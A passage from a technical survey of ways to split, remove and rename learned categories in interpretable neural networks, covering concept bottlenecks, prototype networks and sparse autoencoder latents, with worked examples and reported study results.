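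FunnyBirds also has an example of a successful split that may not help an editor. One prototype became two, one for a red wing together with a leg and the other for a leg alone. The researchers count a fixed combination of parts as a single pattern, so both new prototypes are consistent. But a person who wants the classifier to ignore legs still has to deal with both, and switching off the first would also remove information about red wings.

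### Finding narrower concepts inside a named one

The named concepts of a bottleneck can also be too broad. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, use the example of "contains vegetables", which covers onions and carrots. An ordinary bottleneck passes on a single number for each concept, which leaves little to split. They therefore work with concept embedding models, which pass on a whole list of numbers for each concept:

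embedding = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The network computes c⁺ from the image to represent the concept's presence, and c⁻ to represent its absence. Because c⁺ and c⁻ vary from image to image, the embedding for "contains vegetables" can also carry information about which vegetables there are.

Their method, Concept Splitting, divides the training images according to whether p is above 0.5 and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings in each group. Each latent becomes a candidate sub-concept, and an image has that sub-concept if it activates the latent. A new model then learns to predict these sub-concepts along with the original concepts. People name each sub-concept by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. They can also correct its value on a single image but, unlike users of YoursProtoP, they don't decide how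 the concept is split.

A follow-up paper, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), adds another level, so that the method can find "apple" and then "red apple" within a broader concept. To test this, the researchers withheld the labels of known narrower concepts and checked whether the method rediscovered them. They measured how often an image with the concept scored higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. On computer-drawn kitchens, the average was 80% for ingredients and 79% for variants such as red apples. On bird photographs, where they could test only one level, it was 84%.

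These averages include only the sub-concepts that matched a withheld concept with a score above 70%, so they don't show how many of the discovered sub-concepts a person could recognise. With the added structure, species accuracy on the bird photographs was 73%, compared with 76% for a concept embedding model without the discovered concepts and 80% for an ordinary network. Correcting the value of a discovered concept could improve accuracy, but for some concepts it made no difference or made accuracy worse.

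### Splits that nobody asked for

Sparse autoencoders often divide a category during training through the feature splitting described earlier. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent that responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier to recognise the letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra latent improved the classifier by more than a set amount.

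This kind of split does little harm. Both latents are easy to recognise, and someone who wants to edit everything to do with the letter L can select the two together. Absorption is worse, because a latent that seems to cover a whole category misses some of its members, and a more specific latent represents the category for them instead. The same researchers found that a latent for words starting with S is inactive on "short". A separate latent responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, and its direction includes part of the direction for the letter S. Switching this second latent off sharply reduced the model's ability to give the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from its direction.

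The S latent's strongest examples would not reveal the problem, since they would all start with S. Switching off the latent to stop the model from using the letter would leave the information in place for "short", and perhaps for other words.

This happens because autoencoders are trained to use few latents at a time. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one latent to represent both the word and its first letter without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder learned each feature perfectly when they all occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the latent for the rarer feature came to represent both, and the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever both were present.

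They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in autoencoders that used fewer latents at a time, but changing these settings did not eliminate it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect.

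### Training against splitting and absorption

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that both problems arise because the usual training objectives consider one input at a time. For example, suppose that 100 inputs start with S, and that 10 of them are the word "short". Each input contains one unit of an S direction, and "short" adds one unit of a perpendicular direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct these inputs perfectly either by keeping separate latents for S and "short" or by letting the latent for "short" absorb the S direction.

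A common training penalty is the sum of all activations. With separate latents, the sum is 100 + 10 = 110. With absorption, the S latent is active on only 90 inputs. The other latent must have an activation of √2 on each of its 10 inputs, because it has to produce the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors. The total is then 90 + 14.1 = 104.1, so the penalty is lower with absorption.

C2R adds a penalty computed from each latent's activations across many inputs. It squares each latent's activations, sums them and takes the square root, then adds the results for the two latents.

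| Arrangement | Sum of activations | Penalty across inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for S and "short" | 110 | √100 + √10 = 13.2 |
| "Short" absorbs S | 104.1 | √90 + √20 = 14.0 |
| One latent for S, ignoring "short" | 100 | √100 = 10 |
| Two identical latents for S, with 50 inputs each | 100 | √50 + √50 = 14.1 |

The new penalty is lower for separate latents than for absorption, and lower for one latent than for two identical ones. The usual penalty is the same for one latent as for two identical ones. The first result depends on the numbers, and absorption would have the lower penalty on both measures if "short" made up more than half of the inputs. Jin and colleagues derived a general condition of this kind and found that it held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

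C2R applies this penalty only between each latent and the one whose direction is most similar to its own, because penalizing every pair would also push unrelated categories together. It multiplies the penalty by the square of that similarity, so the penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, C2R had less splitting and absorption than the other methods that reconstructed activations accurately. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had even less of both but reconstructed activations less accurately. C2R's advantage in absorption also held for two larger models with about eight billion weights each. Jin and colleagues caution that C2R may suppress real distinctions between features with moderately similar directions.

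### When no latent matches a feature

Researchers who describe splitting and absorption assume that most latents correspond at least roughly to real features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this assumption on artificial data whose true features are known. The data contained 256 features, each with a random direction in a 64-dimensional space, and an average of up to about eight were active at a time. In some settings, certain features occurred only when another particular feature did, as "short" does with S.

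Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, twenty in each of ten settings. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95 to the true direction. No autoencoder recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that blended two features in the way theory predicts for the best possible dictionary in a simple case. Splits, in which two latents matched the same feature, appeared in 5 of the 20 runs that used 512 latents instead of 256, and in no other runs.

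All 200 autoencoders reached what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but a typical feature's closest latent had a similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the share of true features. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs used a more common training procedure and covered all 165 planned combinations, and again produced no full recoveries or blends. However, a third of these runs had too few latents for full recovery.

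Splitting a latent from such a dictionary would not separate two recognisable things, because the latent does not closely match any feature. The quality of the reconstruction would not reveal this. But the experiment used one set of random directions and the simplest kind of autoencoder, which later designs have modified. It also packed many features into a small space, whereas Chanin and colleagues gave their four artificial features 50 dimensions. Their autoencoder worked well until one feature depended on another. It is unclear which setup is closer to a real language model.

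### The right level of detail

Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a fault. Jin and colleagues consider it harmful when "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", because this hides the broader concept the model uses and fills the dictionary with variations. Chanin and colleagues think either level may be more useful, depending on the context. The second view seems right for editing a model, since one edit may concern all of mathematics and another only geometry.

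In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present evidence that larger dictionaries do not eventually reach a level at which nothing is left to split. They compared autoencoders of different sizes for the language model GPT-2 Small by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of the latents added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Other latents divided more finely what the smaller dictionary already represented.

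Many of these finer latents were combinations. The researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether a smaller set of directions could account for them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The smaller set explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Still, a language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

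Leask and colleagues illustrate how latents can combine with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square. Training encourages a dictionary to use few latents at a time, which favours the nine even though they contain no new information. A larger dictionary's categories can therefore be narrower without being more basic.

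The two dictionaries suit different edits. With the six-latent dictionary, a person can remove blue by switching off one latent, but cannot remove blue squares without affecting other blue things or other squares. The nine-latent dictionary has a separate latent for blue squares, but removing blue means finding and switching off three latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

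Their technique for moving latents between dictionaries could also split a latent, although they used it only for comparison. A person would replace a broad latent with the corresponding narrower ones from a larger dictionary. But two latents are connected if their directions are similar enough, and the technique has to exchange all connected latents together. In the example, "blue" is connected to "blue square", which is connected to "square", which is connected to "red square", and so on, so splitting "blue" by shape would also require replacing the other five latents.

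## Removing a category

People often split a mixed category to remove one part of it. But the network learned its other weights while that part was in use, and removal methods differ mainly in how much they let the rest of the network readjust.

### From a mask to a new model

The least invasive method is a mask, which multiplies the category's connections to the output by zero. The original weights stay in the model, so a person can undo the removal by lifting the mask. Pruning sets the weight itself to zero, often for one class only. In a classifier that computes a weighted sum, masking and pruning the same connection give the same output, and the earlier layers still detect the category.

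Both can leave the remaining weights too small. In the toy model, removing water-A lowered a photograph's score from 2.5 to 1.0. That is below the cut-off of 2.2, so the classifier misses the bird although its beak is still visible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compensate by multiplying the class's remaining positive weights by

1 + (sum of removed weights) / (sum of remaining weights),

which keeps their total the same. In the toy model this factor is 1 + 1.5/1.5 = 2, and the score rises to 2.0. But the weight of water-B also doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0. Someone who wanted the model to ignore water and overlooked water-B would have partly undone their own edit.

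Retraining the network with a penalty for using the category also lets the other weights adapt to the data. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022), a person marks what a prototype shows as something to forget or something to remember, and further training penalises high activations on forgotten patches and low activations on remembered ones. The penalty for forgotten patches covers all of a class's prototypes, so a second prototype cannot simply learn the yellow square that the first one forgot. In the experiment with grey cubes, however, setting grey to zero before retraining worked better than penalising it.

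The most thorough form of removal produces the model that training would have given if the category had never been one of its concepts. Retraining from scratch does this exactly but can take hours, so some methods estimate the result instead.

### FIND

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people mask parts of a text classifier. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which slide pattern detectors along a text. Each network had 30 detectors, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words, and each detector passed on its strongest match in the text. These detectors are the learned categories. People saw each one as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it in the training texts, with stronger matches in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

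With f for the list of detector activations, W for the weights from detectors to classes and b for a constant per class, the edited classifier computes

class probabilities = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Q is the mask, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Q starts as all ones, and setting a column to zeros disables one detector for all classes. The system then freezes the detectors and retrains the final weights on the original data with the mask in place.

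Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the clouds. Ten workers answered each question, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report nothing else about them. In the main experiments, the workers chose the class that a cloud fitted or answered that it could be either. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the detector supported according to W, the system disabled the detector. The workers therefore described the category's members but didn't have to decide whether to remove the category.

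A preliminary experiment tested whether such judgements were informative. The workers rated how well each detector's cloud matched its use, and the researchers used the ratings to divide the detectors into the best, middle and worst ten. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. For a classifier of restaurant reviews, the average F1 over the two classes was 0.732 before any detectors were removed. It fell to 0.676 without the best ten and to 0.710 without the middle ten, and rose to 0.743 without the worst ten. For a second classifier, of product reviews, removing the worst ten lowered F1 from 0.829 to 0.821, so even poorly rated detectors held some useful information.

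The ratings were less informative for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Removing the middle ten units from this network did more damage than removing the best ten. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds misrepresented what these units respond to. If so, the workers may have misjudged the network even though they read the clouds correctly.

Next, the researchers tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the other detected abusive messages. They instructed workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. Another annotator then applied a stricter rule, disabling every detector whose most prominent phrases included a gendered word. To measure bias, the researchers compared the overall false positive rate with the rates for texts that mention men and texts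 that mention women, and added the two differences. They did the same for false negatives.

| Classifier and who chose | Detectors disabled, of 30 | F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, workers | 11.33 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, strict rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
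| Abuse, workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abuse, strict rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

For the biographies, the workers' choices more than halved the gap in false negatives and lowered F1 only slightly. For abusive messages, the same procedure made both gaps larger. Many of the detectors that the workers kept responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. Fewer detectors remained after the removal, so the retrained final weights probably relied more on these mixed ones, much as the toy classifier came to rely more on water-B.

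The strict rule reduced both gaps, but it also discarded whatever the mixed detectors had learned about abuse. Splitting them first might have avoided this loss, but FIND offers no way to split a detector. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list mixed detectors among its limitations, along with the effort involved. The smaller version of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, has 768 units just before its final layer, and a person would have to inspect a cloud for each.

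### Pruning named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the person reads a concept's name instead of a word cloud. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested pruning on pictures of everyday objects, where one class appeared with an irrelevant object in training but not in testing. For example, every training picture of a table might also contain a dog, while the test pictures of tables contained a cat instead.

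They began with ten such cases in which they knew the misleading concept and removed it themselves. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when they also rescaled the remaining weights, so most of the improvement came from rescaling. In three of the ten cases, removal without rescaling slightly lowered accuracy. Rescaling raises a class's score whenever any of its remaining concepts is active, which makes the classifier more likely to choose that class. If accuracy was measured only on pictures of the affected class, as in the later user study, part of the gain may come from this effect rather than from better evidence.

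In the user study, 30 volunteers each worked through nine cases. In each case they saw the five classes the model had to distinguish and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They were asked to remove concepts that might prevent the model from working well in the real world, and were told that concepts unrelated to the class might be good candidates. They did not know which object had accompanied the class in training, and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

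They removed 3.65 concepts per case on average and took 34.3 seconds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the affected class, alongside three baselines. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random from the ten. Greedy pruning also removed the same number, each time choosing the concept whose removal raised accuracy most, which requires test pictures that an ordinary user would not have. Fine-tuning retrained the model on pictures without the misleading object.

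| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Users | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts only | 62.0 | 60.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| With a second predictor | 64.2 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

Random pruning lowered accuracy, so the users' gain came from choosing well and not from having fewer concepts. In the model that used only named concepts, their gain was 83% as large as the gain from greedy pruning and 49% as large as the gain from fine-tuning. They did about as well when the model had a second predictor, through which a removed concept can still affect predictions.

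The results behind these averages varied widely between cases. With the second predictor, accuracy for keyboards that had always appeared with a cat rose from 52.0% to 78.8%, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 76.4% to 81.1%, but accuracy for paintings that had appeared with a lamp stayed at 64.0%. In the model without a second predictor, the users did better than greedy pruning in three cases, which is possible because greedy pruning chooses one concept at a time and may miss a better combination.

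All 30 users improved the model's average accuracy over the nine cases. Of these, 26 improved it in at least six cases, but only 8 improved it in all nine. A person who edits a real model has only one case and can't tell from the list of concepts whether the edit will help.

The study recruited machine learning practitioners and researchers, so its results are weak evidence of how lay users would do, even though the task required no knowledge of the model. The study also favoured removal because every case contained a misleading object, so a user who removed anything that looked unrelated would do well. To find out how often people remove concepts that a model needs, a study would have to include sound models too.

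### Estimating the model without the concept

Pruning leaves the part of the network that recognises concepts unchanged. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) aim for a deeper removal that makes both stages of a bottleneck what they would have been without the concept. Full retraining would fit the concept predictor to the labels of the remaining concepts, then fit the final classifier to the new predictor's outputs.

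Their method estimates the result with an influence function, a formula for how a trained model's weights would change if its training objective changed slightly. Let θ be the weights of the concept predictor, M the set of removed concepts, and Lⱼ(xᵢ) the error on concept j for training image xᵢ. The estimate is

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹ · Σ ∇Lⱼ(xᵢ), summed over all images i and all concepts j not in M.

The gradient ∇Lⱼ is the direction in which the error on concept j increases fastest. After ordinary training, the gradients for all the concepts sum to roughly zero. When some concepts are removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and their sum shows which way the weights should move. H is a table of curvatures, which describe how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying the leftover gradient by the inverse of H gives a step of the right length.

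For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and two concepts, with errors (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)². Training on both gives θ = 2, where the gradients are 2 and −2. If a person removes the second concept, the remaining gradient is 2 and the curvature is 2, so the new weight is 2 − 2/2 = 1, the same as retraining would give. In a real network the curvature changes with the weights, so the step only approximates retraining.

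Removing a concept also shrinks the model, since the predictor has one fewer output. Hu and colleagues keep the original size during the calculation by holding the removed output at zero, then delete that output afterwards. This works because the final classifier is a weighted sum, so an input of zero adds nothing. They then update the final classifier with a second estimate of the same kind.

The table compares the estimate with full retraining after randomly chosen concepts were removed, one of ten from the knee x-ray models and ten of 112 from the bird models.

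| Data | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.84 | 2.36 |
| Birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.21 | 0.59 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.378 | 0.376 | 355.85 | 2.48 |

The estimate took less than 1% of the time retraining took. (Hu and colleagues give 22–30% in their discussion, which doesn't match the running times they list.) The estimate's F1 score was within 0.005 of the retrained model's. This is only indirect evidence that the estimate reproduces the retrained model, because two models can have the same F1 score and make different mistakes.

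An editor can use the same formula before removing a concept to estimate how much the removal will affect the model. Hu and colleagues used it to rank the bird concepts by influence. Removing up to ten of the most influential concepts reduced F1 by more than 0.025, while removing as many of the least influential changed it by less than 0.005. The ranking measures how much the model depends on each concept, but a misleading concept can have as much influence as a sound one. The experiments that compared the estimate with retraining removed concepts at random, so they show that the estimate is fast and close to retraining, but not that removing a concept improves a model.

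### Letting the system choose

If the aim is only higher accuracy, an algorithm could select the concepts. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, CBM-HNMU, that does this for classes an image network often confuses.

1. The system trains a small concept bottleneck to imitate the network on the confused classes. A language model writes the concept names, and CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scores how well each name fits the image patches that the network responds to.
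2. It looks for concepts that lowered the score of the correct class or raised the score of a wrongly predicted one, adds up these effects over a set of validation images, and sets the weights of the worst offenders to zero.
3. It trains the original network to reproduce the edited bottleneck's predictions for the confused classes, and its own earlier predictions for all others.

Because of the last step, the final network needs no bottleneck. Accuracy improved for all the networks tested, by about one percentage point on average and at most by 2.64.

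The choice of concepts explains only part of this gain. When Xiong and colleagues removed concepts at random and kept everything else the same, between 8% and 75% of the gain remained, depending on the network and the data. The third step trains the network on validation images it had not learned from before, which may help regardless of which concepts the system removes. In the pruning study, where no training followed, random removal did harm. The two results suggest that the remaining gain came from the training step rather than the random removal.

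In one of the corrected mistakes, a network had classified a sword lily as a bougainvillea. The system had removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" as a concept for sword lilies. A spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as the arum lily, and neither sword lilies nor bougainvilleas have one. The removal may still have been useful, because the concept could stand for something else that the centres of the two flowers have in common, but a gardener would learn little about the error from the concept's name.

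Thirty paid non-experts also took part, but only to rate concepts the system had already chosen. On average, they agreed that the concepts were cues for the correct class, for the wrong class and for both. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the system removes concepts that mislead people as well as the network. But the ratings would fit equally well if the concepts were real properties of both classes and so didn't help to tell them apart.

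### Replacing instead of deleting

*A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes HNI, an interface in which people replace the visual parts they reject. For each class, it shows image patches of the four parts that matter most to the network, along with 21 other candidates, and the person picks the best four of the 25. One network recognised school buses partly by their wheels and the foliage behind them. A person can replace both with more distinctive parts, since the foliage is irrelevant and other vehicles also have wheels.

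The class therefore keeps four pieces of evidence, which avoids the drop in scores that made rescaling necessary after pruning. A second network learns to classify images from the chosen parts and their spatial relations. The original network then learns to reproduce the second network's predictions for the edited classes while keeping its own original predictions for all other classes.

In the main experiment, people edited the vehicle classes of a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object. Experts in machine learning raised accuracy on vehicles from 68.78% to 72.28%. Twenty-two people with no particular background in the field raised it to 71.13%, about two thirds of the experts' gain. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes did not fall in either case. On six smaller datasets, edits to two or three classes raised accuracy on those classes by 3 to 10 percentage points and took about a minute of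 human work per class.

These gains are measured against the original network, so they include any effect of the additional training itself. The random removals in CBM-HNMU show that this effect can be large. A fair test would give the network the same training with its original four parts, or with four parts chosen at random. The difference between the two groups of people is better evidence that judgement matters, but it is only 1.15 percentage points.

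People can also remove a relation between parts while keeping the parts. In another experiment, the training pictures showed every toy bus from one angle, every military vehicle from another and every tank from a third. The parts the network used were sensible, but their relative positions led to errors on vehicles seen from new angles. The users deleted all the relations, and accuracy improved on a test set that showed each vehicle from every angle. Relative position often helps to identify an object, so deleting all the relations would be too drastic in general.

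### Removing a latent for good

To remove a latent, people usually keep the sparse autoencoder attached to the model and hold the latent's activation at zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used human judgement to choose which latents to remove. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together, and found the latents that it relied on. They then inspected examples for each latent and zeroed the latents they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those for gendered words. Latents have an advantage over the detectors in FIND because training encourages them to separate such properties, but absorption can still hide part of a category in another latent.

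Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, writes the removal into an image classifier's own weights, so that the autoencoder is no longer necessary afterwards. If the latent's direction has the entry cⱼ at position j, each weight wⱼ that the final layer applies to that position becomes

new wⱼ = wⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|).

A higher α suppresses the latent more strongly. In a network that distinguishes ten classes, suppressing the main latent for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. Using the same latents to steer the network on each input had a similar effect, but the edited weights need no extra computation.

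The formula reduces the weights for all classes at every position the latent uses, so other latents whose directions use some of the same positions also lose influence. These side effects were small with ten classes and larger in a network with 100, where the classes shared more latents.

Flovik also calculates how strong a suppression a class can withstand. With x for the activations and w for the class's weights, the score reaches zero at approximately

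α = Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ |cⱼ|wⱼxⱼ,

where the top line is the class's original score, leaving out its constant, and the bottom line is the part that depends on the latent. A low value means that the class relies heavily on the latent, so an editor could use it to find out which classes a removal would damage.

### Useful in one place and misleading in another

One latent in Flovik's network responded to tower-like shapes in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, presumably because the network can also recognise a church by its windows or steeple. Someone who looked only at the example pictures might expect accuracy to fall most on churches. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that tower-like shapes had counted as evidence against a chain saw.

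When classes conflict like this, pruning has an advantage over the other methods because a person can remove the tower for one class and keep it for another. FIND's mask, as its workers used it, disables a detector for every class, and Flovik's formula reduces weights for all classes.

Pruning by class does not help when people use the same model in two settings with conflicting needs. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to tell Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. Many detectors for the atheist class responded to the names of people who posted there, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Based on crowd workers' answers, the system disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 detectors. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

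The names are a reliable cue as long as the same people keep posting, but they are useless elsewhere. Removing the detectors lowers F1 by 0.025 on newsgroup posts and raises it by 0.068 on web pages. If F1 could be averaged over the two kinds of text, the removal would improve the average unless newsgroup posts made up more than about 73% of the classifier's input. The word clouds don't show that share, so the workers could not have taken it into account.

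The difference can also be too small to matter. In a classifier of clothing reviews, the system disabled six detectors based on the workers' answers. One responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often come from satisfied parents. Disabling the six detectors lowered F1 on clothing reviews from 0.862 to 0.856 and raised it on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

Someone who needs the classifier in both settings can keep two versions. With a mask, both versions use the same detectors, so only the mask and the retrained final weights have to be stored separately. The user then has to know which kind of text they are classifying, which is usually obvious for a newsgroup post or a web page.

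## Naming and renaming categories

Renaming a category doesn't change the network's output, as in the toy model, but people use the names to decide which categories to merge, split or remove, so a new name can change their later edits. For example, two latents named "coffee" look like duplicates until someone renames one of them "words that contain *coff*". The thirty volunteers who pruned concept bottlenecks also chose what to remove from a list of names, so a misleading name could have led them to remove a concept the model needed.

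People can look at examples of a category and then name it, as participants in the splitting study did for their concepts A and B. In concept bottlenecks and in the language model Steerling-8B, concepts get their names from the training labels. Concepts named this way don't always match human ones, as the earlier example of "has stripes" showed, although De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) assume that they do in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*.

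### Labels written by a language model

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many for people to name by hand. A language model usually writes the labels instead, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*.

1. A program collects passages of text that activate the latent.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short description, which becomes the label.
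3. A language model receives the label and some new passages, and predicts the latent's activation on them.
4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

With p for the predicted activation, h for the actual one, and p̄ and h̄ for their averages,

score = E[(p − p̄)(h − h̄)] / √(E[(p − p̄)²] · E[(h − h̄)²]).

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

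A label's score depends heavily on which new passages are chosen to test it. Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff" but has the label "coffee", and each activation is counted as 1 or 0. A random sample of 1,000 passages might include 50 that mention coffee and 2 that mention coffins. The label is wrong about only the two coffin passages, and its score is 0.98. Adding 50 more passages about coffins lowers the score to 0.68.

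A label can also be too broad. For example, a latent labelled "drinks" might respond only to coffee. On a random sample of 50 passages about coffee, 10 about other drinks and 940 about neither, the label scores 0.91. Adding 50 passages about tea and wine lowers the score to 0.65. In both examples, the error is hard to detect from the random sample because few of the inputs in it would reveal the error.

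Even a fair score measures only how well the label predicts activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained autoencoders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the language model learned.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested whether the published successes with latents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, generalize. They used Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, and a public set of autoencoders, one for each of its 32 layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, which the language model o4-mini labeled.

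The first example was a latent in layer 18 whose label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was largely accurate. It responded to mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, though not to some specialist words such as "ristretto". Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

A latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". To test whether the latent also affected the model's use of that word, Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model continued with "coffin". With the latent turned down, it used other words, such as "casket". The model could evidently still write about the object, so the latent seems to affect the word rather than the idea.

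This intervention was stronger than removing the latent. The researchers used a steering coefficient of −20, while by their description −1 would cancel the latent's contribution. The result supports their reading of what the latent does, but removing it might not have been enough to suppress "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues define part of a network as representing a concept if it is active when the concept is present and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. The layer 29 latent meets both conditions for the string "coff" but not for coffee. Another latent, which supposedly represented Morocco, responded to "mor" in words like "morsel" and "morals". Because the labels did not reveal these mismatches, Ronge and colleagues conclude that people should judge latents mainly by the effects of changing them. They compare this to approving a drug based on its tested effects, without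 fully understanding how it works.

One reply is that a label can be approximate and still useful, as ordinary words are. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that words leave out most of the detail of what they describe, which is why people can use them in so many situations. Someone searching for latents related to coffee would be glad to find the one in layer 29. Someone who wants a recipe assistant to stop suggesting coffee could switch it off and probably never notice that this also suppresses coffins, though the side effect would matter in an assistant for undertakers.

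The reply works for searching but is less convincing for editing, where a person has to know which errors matter before relying on the name. Still, this error is easy to fix. The label "words that contain *coff*" fits both the inputs and the funeral experiment, and a person who reads it knows what to expect from the edit. Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of labels is this misleading.

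Their other examples are harder to fix with a better label. Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, the researchers listed ten words or phrases that should activate its latent most. The matching latent had the highest total activation for only two of the five lists. Someone who wanted to remove café culture but keep the drink could therefore not safely choose among these latents by their labels.

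One of the five latents, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to the word "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". It seems to respond to the surrounding phrase rather than to the drinks its label names. Another latent, supposedly for discussions of climate change, was active on almost 97% of all words and word fragments. Removing it would affect nearly every sentence the model processes, which the label doesn't suggest.

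### Labels based on what a latent does

The coffee labels are based on the text that activates a latent, but an editor also needs to know how the latent affects the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work this out from the model's weights, without example texts. They take the direction that a latent adds to the activations and calculate which words it would make more likely to come next. For one latent, the list included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

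A latent passed the researchers' test if its top ten words were similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models passed. This share depends on the cut-offs they set, so a latent that failed is not necessarily meaningless. Some latents may affect what the model pays attention to without favouring any particular word.

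Liu and Deng then checked the predicted effects by switching latents off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1. They compared pairs of latents whose directions had similar lengths, one that had passed and one that had failed. Removing the latent that had passed caused the larger change in the score of its top word in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the set of comparisons. An editor can therefore use a name based on such a list to predict something about the effect of removal, at least on individual words.

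In Llama 3.1, this kind of latent was almost absent from the early layers but made up more than half of the latents in the final layer. Many early latents instead recognised particular words in the input. This fits the coffin case, since a latent in layer 29 of 32 may well serve mainly to promote a piece of a word. Someone who labelled it by the topic of the surrounding text would easily miss that.

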